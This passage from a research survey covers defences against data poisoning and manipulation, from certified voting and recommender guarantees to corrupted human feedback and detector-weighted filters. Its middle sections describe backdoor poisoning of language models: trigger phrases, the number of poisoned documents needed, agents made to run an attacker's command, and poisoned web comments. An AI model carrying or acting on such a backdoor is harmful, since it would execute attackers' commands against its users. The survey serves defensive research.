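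*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves somewhat on the original certificates by cutting the data more finely and putting each piece in several overlapping subsets. But there may not be much more to gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs a certain number of clean examples, no method can tolerate more false ones than roughly the size of the dataset divided by that number. If this is true, partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its classifiers learn from as little data as possible. The certificate would then be weak because the task needs a lot of data, whatever the defence.

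The guarantee requires a much smaller loss of accuracy when attackers can change only the labels. Each classifier can then learn general visual features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's label-only version classified 89% of the photos correctly, and its correct classifications of half the test photos were guaranteed to withstand 392 false labels. The general version guaranteed this for nine additions or removals of training photos.

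### Certificates that count fake users

PORE, the recommender by Jia and colleagues, uses similar voting but measures an attack by the number of fake users instead of false ratings. It draws many random samples of users, trains a small recommender on each sample, and recommends the ten items that get the most votes. A fake user can affect only the samples that include it, however many items it rates. The attacker may know every genuine rating, the algorithm and all its settings.

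Jia and colleagues tested PORE on three MovieLens collections, the largest with about ten million ratings. For the two smaller ones, with 943 and 6,040 users, they usually trained 100,000 recommenders on samples of 200 and 500 users, respectively. Voting had little effect on accuracy when nobody attacked. In a comparison with somewhat larger samples, they measured what share of the ten recommended films the user had rated without the system having seen the rating. For a standard recommender, the share was 33.1% on the 943-user collection and 27.0% on the 6,040-user one, compared with 33.3% and 26.3% for PORE built on the same recommender.

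For the collection with 943 users, if each recommender votes for one film, such a system could withstand the most fake users when all recommenders trained only on honest users vote for the same film.

- With ten fake users, about 9.5% of the samples that include a given honest user contain no fakes, so the favourite keeps at least 9.5% of that user's votes. To push it off a list of ten, the attacker has to lift ten other films above it. Splitting the remaining 90.5% ten ways gives each about 9.05%, which is just too little.
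- With eleven fake users, the clean share falls to 7.5%, and the attacker can give ten films about 9.25% each.

The guarantee therefore ends at ten fake users, about 1% of the total. The same calculation for the collection with 6,040 users gives 27, or about 0.4%. The outputs of real recommenders seldom match so completely, so for most users the guarantee will end at fewer fake users. Smaller samples would extend the guarantee to more fake users but make each recommender less accurate. The guarantee is still stronger than that of an earlier voting method designed for classifiers, which guaranteed nothing on the largest collection once there was a single fake user.

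To work out how many of PORE's recommendations are safe, a marketplace operator needs a set of ratings known to contain no fakes, which it may not have when under attack. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many people will see a film that the attacker wants to promote. Unlike Christiano's filter, PORE doesn't learn from experience, so a fake user has the same influence after a year of false ratings as on its first day.

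### When most of the data is false

A vote fails once false examples are in most of the parts. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study what a learner can still achieve when most of the data is false. They require the learner to output a short list of answers with at least one good answer in it, instead of a single answer.

False data that resemble the honest data can shift the answer only slightly. False data that would shift it a lot look different, so an algorithm can separate them into their own cluster. Suppose 100 honest people estimate the cost of a repair at around $200, and 900 manipulators give other figures. A false cluster needs about as many members as the honest one to be equally believable, so the manipulators can build about nine. A list of ten estimates, one per cluster, would then include one close to $200.

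In general, if a fraction α of the data is false, the list can be as short as about 1/(1 − α) in favourable cases. For estimating an average, the best entry on the list has an error of at most about

σ / √(1 − α)

apart from logarithmic factors, where σ limits how widely the honest data spread. With 90% false data this is about three times σ, and with 99% it is ten times. These are rough answers, and collecting more data of the same quality does not improve the bound. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods all had this weakness, and that it carries over to any later choice from the list.

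The learner needs a small amount of trusted data to make that choice. Charikar and colleagues expect about log m verified examples to be enough for a list of m answers, so a handful could be enough to choose among ten. Christiano's result for m groups with different tastes has a similar structure, with each user's own experience serving as the trusted data.

The general theorem of Charikar and colleagues requires convex losses, which roughly means that the learner can keep reducing its loss in small steps without getting stuck in a poor solution. The losses used to train deep networks are not convex. The theorem also assumes that the honest examples are drawn independently from one source, which is a poor description of data from the web.

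### How few documents can corrupt a language model?

Engineers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. In post-training, engineers use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by the share of the data that the attacker controlled. Controlling a fixed share takes more pages as datasets grow, so large models seemed safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 6 to 260 billion tokens.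 Their false documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a behaviour they chose partly because it is easy to measure.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 false documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. When the researchers fine-tuned finished models, the number of false examples also mattered much more than their share. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

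The number of false examples an attack needs can be above or below 250, however. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs in which researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters so that a hidden trigger would make it misuse a software tool. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 false examples, even when they were 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), where the attack aimed at a different behaviour, poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90%.

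Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for a more dangerous behaviour, in which the trigger makes an AI agent run the attacker's command on its user's computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then gave them clean post-training. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. When the trigger was text that could occur in an ordinary request, the success rate was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string planted in the task, the rate for the largest model was 10.5%.

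A share of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents in this experiment. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the rare string, the success rate fell to 1.4% in a single run. The earlier result therefore does not prove that 250 web pages can take over a commercial chatbot. But the risk appears to grow with the size of the model, and clean post-training does not reliably remove it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, but the same kind of training left the backdoor almost unchanged in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

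Getting documents into a training set takes moderate effort. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of comments planted on web pages would survive filtering and reach a training set. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to post on between 100,000 and a million pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

The vote is far from protecting a large language model. To certify an answer against 250 added documents, it needs a lead of 501, and so at least 501 models that all agree. If the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study were divided among them, each would get about 520 million. At that study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original. A vote among models this small would be hard to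 corrupt, but its answers would be too poor for most people to want.

Guarantees about average performance don't help much against a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on standard tests after pretraining, and none ran the command on a set of ordinary requests. A proof that average accuracy barely changes would hold for these models despite the backdoor. For the same reason, a learner could not use a few trusted examples to pick the clean model from a list unless some of the examples happened to contain the trigger.

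### When the raters lie

Post-training often relies on people who compare two answers and say which is better. Engineers fit a reward model that predicts these judgements, then adjust the language model to score well on it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It resembles the marketplace much more than pretraining does, because raters have accounts and keep sending reports.

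Recent theory gives guarantees against dishonest raters, usually for simple models. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider a learner that gets one comparison per round and tries to do well in its worst outcomes. If at most C of the labels in K rounds are false, its regret is at most of order

(d/κ)·√(K/τ) + d·C/(κ·τ)

apart from smaller terms. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, κ describes how comparisons depend on rewards, and τ is the share of worst outcomes that the learner cares about. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, and the second is the cost of the lies. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how its actions change the situation.

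The regret added by false labels grows in proportion to C. If dishonest raters supply 1% of the labels indefinitely, C grows in proportion to K, and the bound on regret per round never approaches zero. Christiano's bound does approach zero under such an attack, because it depends on the number of dishonest raters, and each expert can stop relying on them.

Learning from fixed datasets has a similar problem. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this theory to several agents that learn from comparisons, some of them false. According to the paper, the best guarantees in related problems leave an error proportional to the false share of the data, while guarantees that need less complete data leave an error proportional to the square root of that share. If 1% of the data is false, these errors are 0.01 and 0.1 before constants. *Robust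 Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes defences against these attacks for a popular method that skips the reward model, because earlier work on fixed datasets had mostly dealt with random mistakes.

Other work assumes that raters have opinions to promote. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. It also defines a weaker version that allows a small gain. Both definitions apply to one rater at a time, so they do not cover a group that lies together. The system by Farhadkhani and colleagues caps each person's influence however many examples they supply, and people who supply few have less influence. It performed well compared with standard methods on a language model fine-tuned with tweets. The cap also applies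 to honest people, so a few experts with good reasons for an unusual view have no more influence than anyone else.

Experiments have repeatedly shown that malicious comparisons can steer a model. Theory is a little more reassuring about attackers who can only add comparisons to a fixed dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a proof that they may need to add a large number. The paper itself develops attacks that instead flip the labels of existing comparisons.

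### Attackers who watch the model learn

Most certificates assume that the attacker prepares all the false data before training begins. But a rater can watch how a model changes and choose the next lie accordingly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates for this case. In its setting, each new data point has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker, who sees the model's whole history and may send anything within set limits.

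The proof assigns a number to every state of the model, which can be thought of as damage the attacker has stored up for later. Suppose that in every state, whatever the attacker sends, the damage done now plus the expected change in stored damage is at most 0.2. Over many rounds, the changes in stored damage cancel except for the first and last values, so the long-run average damage is at most 0.2. Any assignment of numbers gives a valid limit, and a computer can search for one that makes the limit low.

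Bose and colleagues did this for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of features. On three image collections with 1% to 5% false data, every attack they tried did less damage than the certified maximum. They also applied the method to a linear reward model, which scored answers using features from BERT, an older language model. They left deep networks trained on human feedback to future work.

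### Which guarantees reach deployed scale?

Some comparable guarantees exist for running systems. DSybil's limit on bad recommendations stayed low on real votes from Digg. Christiano's filter for expert advice would fit in a laptop's memory for a site with a million users and 100 experts, but the reputation algorithm is still too slow for a site that large.

The guarantees described here do not exist for large trained models. Partition and vote works with any network, but at this scale it either protects against too few poisoned documents or leaves each model with too little data. The lists of Charikar and colleagues, the certificates of Bose and colleagues and the regret bound of Ni and Lai all depend on simpler mathematics than a language model's. Hu and colleagues recommend accepting that some poison will get through and checking an agent's commands before it runs them.

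The reward model may be the easiest part of a language model to protect, because engineers know who supplied each label. They could divide the raters, instead of the labels, into 101 groups and train a small reward model on each group's judgements, using features that all the groups share. A dishonest rater would then affect only one vote, however many labels that rater filed, so 50 dishonest raters could not overturn a unanimous verdict. None of the works above tests this arrangement. The certificate also covers only one verdict at a time, whereas tuning a language model uses a great many, and the attacker needs to change only the close ones that matter.

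## How do guarantees and detection compare, and can they be combined?

A detector stops working once manipulators find a way around it, and the platform may not notice. A worst-case guarantee holds whatever the manipulators do, but it may be too weak to be useful. The table compares Christiano's algorithms with the detectors that platforms use now.

| | Manipulation-resistant learning | Detection |
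|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | Honest users report truthfully and keep control of their accounts | Manipulators differ from honest users in something the platform records |
| What it bounds | The total regret of every honest set | Nothing, though tests measure accuracy on known attacks |
| Cost when nobody attacks | Almost none for expert advice; some bad offers accepted for reputation | Honest reports removed by mistake |
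| Response to a new attack | The same bound | Accuracy can fall to chance |
| Who bears the errors | Honest users who get worse recommendations | Honest users whose reports disappear, and readers of the fakes that stay up |
| Computing cost | Low for expert advice, very high for reputation | Low enough to screen every review before publication |
| Record in use | No deployment found | Hundreds of millions of reviews blocked each year |

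On a site that nobody attacks, the filter that starts by trusting everyone does less harm than a detector. Only users outside H worsen its bound, so if all users are honest, the bound is of the same order as the ordinary bound for pooled data. A detector still makes mistakes when there are no fakes. At the error rate of the review classifier described earlier, it would flag about 44 of every 1,000 genuine reviews. Some other methods with guarantees have larger drawbacks than the filter, however. The influence limiter discards part of what each honest newcomer contributes, and the reputation algorithm has to keep accepting some offers that look bad.

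A proof that covers every possible sequence of reports also covers attacks that nobody has seen before, but its bound can still be useless. The graph version, for example, gives a small bound only if manipulators have few honest friends, and the fake accounts on Renren had millions.

The two approaches also distribute harm differently. A detector's mistakes silence particular honest users, who can see that their review is gone and complain. The losses that a regret bound allows are harder to see. With 100 manipulators among 10,000 users and ten decisions each, the bound given earlier allows an average loss of 0.33 per honest user, or about 3,200 in total. It would still hold if about 320 honest users had all ten of their purchases spoiled and everyone else lost nothing. The bound also applies to those 320 users as a separate group, but it is too loose for a group that small to rule this out.

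### Has anyone tested one against the other?

There is no known deployment of Christiano's algorithms, and no known experiment compares them with a modern detector. The dissertation contains proofs but no experiments.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from a marketplace for AI agents. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, studied x402, where software agents buy online services from one another for a median payment of one cent. Their system rates a new provider for a particular buyer by following money along routes with three steps:

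1. The buyer has paid a provider it already knows.
2. Another buyer has paid that same provider.
3. This second buyer has also paid the new provider.

The new provider's rating is the amount that could flow along all such routes, given the size of each payment. Fake buyers can pay the attacker's own provider any amount, since the attacker gets the money back. But to join a route, they must also pay a provider that the attacker doesn't own. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who pays such providers m dollars gets a rating of at most m, however many fake buyers there are.

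The new rating was tested by replaying 90 days of real payments and checking which new provider each of 813 buyers tried next. The best version of the rating put that provider first for 22.8% of the buyers. This was nearly as accurate as ordinary collaborative filtering, which counted how many similar buyers had paid each provider and managed 23.2%. A simulated attacker needed $8,259 to reach the top of all 813 lists under the new rating, and $358 under collaborative filtering.

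It was weaker when the attacker wanted only a place in the top 25, which cost $554 against $50. The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers a buyer already uses, and that no honest buyer has paid the provider being promoted. A merchant could break the second assumption by first selling a decent service at a loss. The comparison included no detector, so it shows that this guarantee beats an undefended recommender, but not whether it beats a defended one.

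Some large sites limit influence instead of just removing accounts, but without a proven bound on honest users' losses. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* gives two examples. Community Notes, on the social network X, selects notes that people from different camps rate as helpful. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, deducts a point of reputation from users when they vote an answer down. These systems show that such rules can run at scale, but provide little evidence of how well the algorithms with proofs would do.

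### When the guarantee holds and the service gets worse

A guarantee protects only what it measures. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, demonstrated this with a recommender that has a proved limit on unwanted videos. It relies on the "Not Interested" button and works as follows:

1. A model estimates the risk that a given user will flag a given video.
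2. The system hides every video whose risk is above a cut-off, which is the same for everyone.
3. It chooses the most lenient cut-off that keeps the average share of flagged videos, in a held-out sample of users, below a limit α.
4. It fills the gaps with videos that the user has already watched and not flagged.

If future users resemble those in the sample, the expected share of unwanted videos stays below α. This method is called conformal risk control.

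Now suppose some users flag videos they have no objection to. If K of the Q users in the sample do this, and they flag an average share r of what they are shown, De Toni and colleagues prove that the limit for honest users becomes

α − r · K/(Q + 1)

If the limit is 2% and 1% of users flag half of their videos, honest users should see at most about 1.5% unwanted videos. The attack makes the guarantee tighter because the false flags use up part of the 2%.

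(The proof contains a slip. It divides the honest users' total by Q, when there are only Q − K honest users. This hardly matters when K is 1% of Q, but it does matter for a large group that flags nothing. If half of the sample never flagged a video, honest users could see twice the promised share.)

The damage appears in what α doesn't measure. Most people rarely flag videos, so a few who flag often can dominate the average. If ordinary users flag one video in 1,000 and 1% of users start flagging one in ten, the average roughly doubles. To bring it down, the system has to hide more and more harmless videos from everybody and replace them with repeats.

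De Toni and colleagues simulated this with real data from the video platform Kuaishou. They measured quality mainly by nDCG, a standard score that is higher when the videos a user wants appear nearer the top of the list. A coordinated 1% of users, about 40 people in their sample, cut nDCG for everyone else by up to 20%. Eight people, flagging a tenth of the videos they saw, cut it by about 10%. They also cut recall, the share of wanted videos that make it into the list, by about 60%. In the worst case, 80% of the recommended videos were repeats.

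These figures come from the strongest attack, which flags the videos with the lowest estimated risk because the system hides those last. Outsiders cannot normally see the risk scores, though they might be able to reconstruct them. When the eight attackers flagged the most-liked videos instead, nDCG fell by about 2% and recall by about 10%. Flagging videos from one category reduced that category's exposure no more than flagging the same number at random, so a group could worsen the service for everyone but couldn't use the button to suppress a particular kind of creator. The attacks were simulated offline, and a live platform might notice them or respond differently.

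The remedy was to calibrate a separate cut-off for each user, using only that user's history. False flags then affect only the person who files them. Under the strongest attack, this raised nDCG by up to 0.3 and recall by up to 0.4, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and reduced repeats by about 99%. The limit on unwanted videos still held. Some of the gain probably has nothing to do with the attack. Most people flag so little that their own limits require the system to replace only about 1.5 videos in a list of 20, so they would benefit from a personal cut-off even without an attack.

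Like learning alone, this protects users from manipulators but requires enough data from each user. The calibration rule adds 1/(q + 1) to the flagged share for a user with q past interactions, so it cannot certify a limit of 1% until that user has at least 99. People may watch 99 short videos in a day or two, but few buy 99 things from one shop. De Toni and colleagues suggest that newcomers could start with the tolerance of their friends or of similar users. That would shorten the wait, but it would also let manipulators influence newcomers.

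This attack would count as harm under Christiano's bound if users reported how much they liked their recommendations, because tedious repeats would then raise their losses. The harm would not show up in those losses if the platform asked only whether a video was offensive.

### Letting a detector set the starting point

The simplest way to combine the two defences is to remove suspicious accounts first and run a manipulation-resistant algorithm on the rest. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 users are manipulators, and a detector classifies 90% of each group correctly. It removes 2,700 manipulators and 700 honest users. The algorithm then faces 300 manipulators instead of 3,000, which cuts the bound for the remaining honest users by about two thirds. If manipulators learn to evade the detector, the algorithm still limits the damage. But the 700 honest users who were removed no longer influence the results,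 and the platform will never learn that it misjudged them.

Another approach combines several signals to limit what an author can gain by faking any one of them. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* proposes ranking authors by their lowest score across different signals. An author who scores 0.3 on one signal and 0.8 on another gets 0.3. In a simplified model, either some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs, or cheating can gain this author at most 0.5, the gap between the two honest scores. In simulations with made-up data, fake networks and floods of generated papers lost rank once they grew beyond a small size. However, the method also made honest authors' ranks match the quality of their work less closely.

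A third possibility is to use the detector's score as an initial estimate that the user's reports can then correct. In Christiano's prior-based filter, the score could serve as θ, the prior probability that a user is honest. The filter starts with a weight of θ on advising the user and 1 − θ on abstaining, and the loss incurred while learning about that user depends on how far the weight on the right choice still has to grow.

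Christiano gives every user the same θ. However, the proof of Lemma 10 in the dissertation treats each user separately and then adds up the results, so it works equally well if user u has a starting probability θᵤ of their own. This extension is not in the dissertation, but it follows directly. The total learning cost becomes

F = Σ log(1/θᵤ) over users in H + Σ log(1/(1 − θᵤ)) over everyone else

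and the regret of H is at most of order √(T_H · (F + log M)), where T_H is the number of decisions made for honest users. The platform has to fix θᵤ before it learns from that user's first report. Apart from that, the score can come from any detector, good or bad, and the bound still holds.

Take the same 10,000 users, of whom 3,000 are manipulators:

- **Base rate only.** Everyone starts at 0.7, and F = 7,000 · log(1/0.7) + 3,000 · log(1/0.3), or about 6,109.
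- **A working detector.** It gives the truth a probability of 0.9 for nine users in ten, and 0.1 for the others. F = 9,000 · log(1/0.9) + 1,000 · log(1/0.1), or about 3,251.
- **An evaded detector.** It is right about honest users but gives every manipulator a 0.9 chance of being honest. F = 7,000 · log(1/0.9) + 3,000 · log(1/0.1), or about 7,645.

The regret bound grows with the square root of F, so the working detector lowers it by about 27% and the evaded one raises it by about 12%. For ten decisions per user and 100 experts, the bound for each honest user is about 3.0 with the base rate, 2.2 with the working detector and 3.3 with the evaded one, ignoring constants.

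This helps less than removing suspicious accounts would, but it excludes nobody. An honest user whom the detector misjudges starts with little influence and gains more as their reports prove useful, while a manipulator who fools the detector starts with a lot of influence and loses it.

θᵤ is the chance that a user belongs to H, a group of honest users with the same tastes, which may be much smaller than the set of all honest users. Suppose the 7,000 honest users split evenly into two groups that want different things. For either group, the working detector now gives F = 9,403, because it classifies 3,150 people in the other group as honest, and their reports point to the wrong expert. Ignoring the detector and starting everyone at 0.35 would give F = 6,475. Halving the detector's scores lowers F to 5,783, but to choose that factor the platform has to estimate how many honest users agree,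 which the detector doesn't measure.

### Why confident scores are dangerous

Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes by the detector weaken the bound severely. If the detector gives a manipulator a probability of exactly 1 of being honest, the option to abstain starts with a weight of zero, and multiplying can never raise it. Every expert will then keep advising that account however much it lies, and the bound becomes infinite.

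Scores close to 1 do similar damage. The next table uses the same two detectors and changes only their confidence. The percentages compare the regret bound with the bound for the base rate alone.

| Scores for "honest" and "manipulator" | F, working detector | Change in bound | F, evaded detector | Change in bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 3,618 | −23% | 6,390 | +2% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 3,251 | −27% | 7,645 | +12% |
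| 0.99 and 0.01 | 4,696 | −12% | 13,886 | +51% |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 6,917 | +6% | 20,730 | +84% |

In the last row, a detector that is right about 90% of users does more harm than having no detector. An operator should therefore cap the scores, however high the detector's confidence. A cap of 0.8 looks attractive here because it keeps most of the benefit and almost eliminates the risk. The cap shouldn't depend on the detector's own estimate of its accuracy, because that estimate can be badly wrong during the kind of attack that matters, as it was in Swarup and colleagues' experiments.

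The filter that starts by trusting everyone tolerates wrong scores better. It could start each user at θᵤ instead of 1. By the argument behind Lemma 11, each member of H would then add (1 − θᵤ)² to F, and everyone else would add θᵤ². Even a completely wrong score adds at most 1, so the scores need no cap. In the example, F would be 2,100 with the base rate, 900 with the working detector and 2,500 with the evaded one, compared with 3,000 when everyone starts at 1. This filter is therefore the better choice when users report on every expert. Its weaker guarantee rules it out when they report only on what they tried, and it offers less protection against accounts that flood the system with reports.

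When the prior-based filter is necessary, the operator can protect against a bad detector by entering every expert twice, with one copy using the detector's scores and the other using the base rate. The proof of the regret bound (Theorem 12) depends only on the filter of the expert in question, so the learner does nearly as well as whichever copy has the lower penalty. Doubling the number of experts adds only log 2, or about 0.7, to a penalty in the thousands. Both copies must share one learning rate. If that rate is chosen for the base-rate copy, a working detector lowers the bound by about 23% instead of 27%, and an evaded or overconfident one leaves it practically unchanged. The system also needs twice the memory and computing time.
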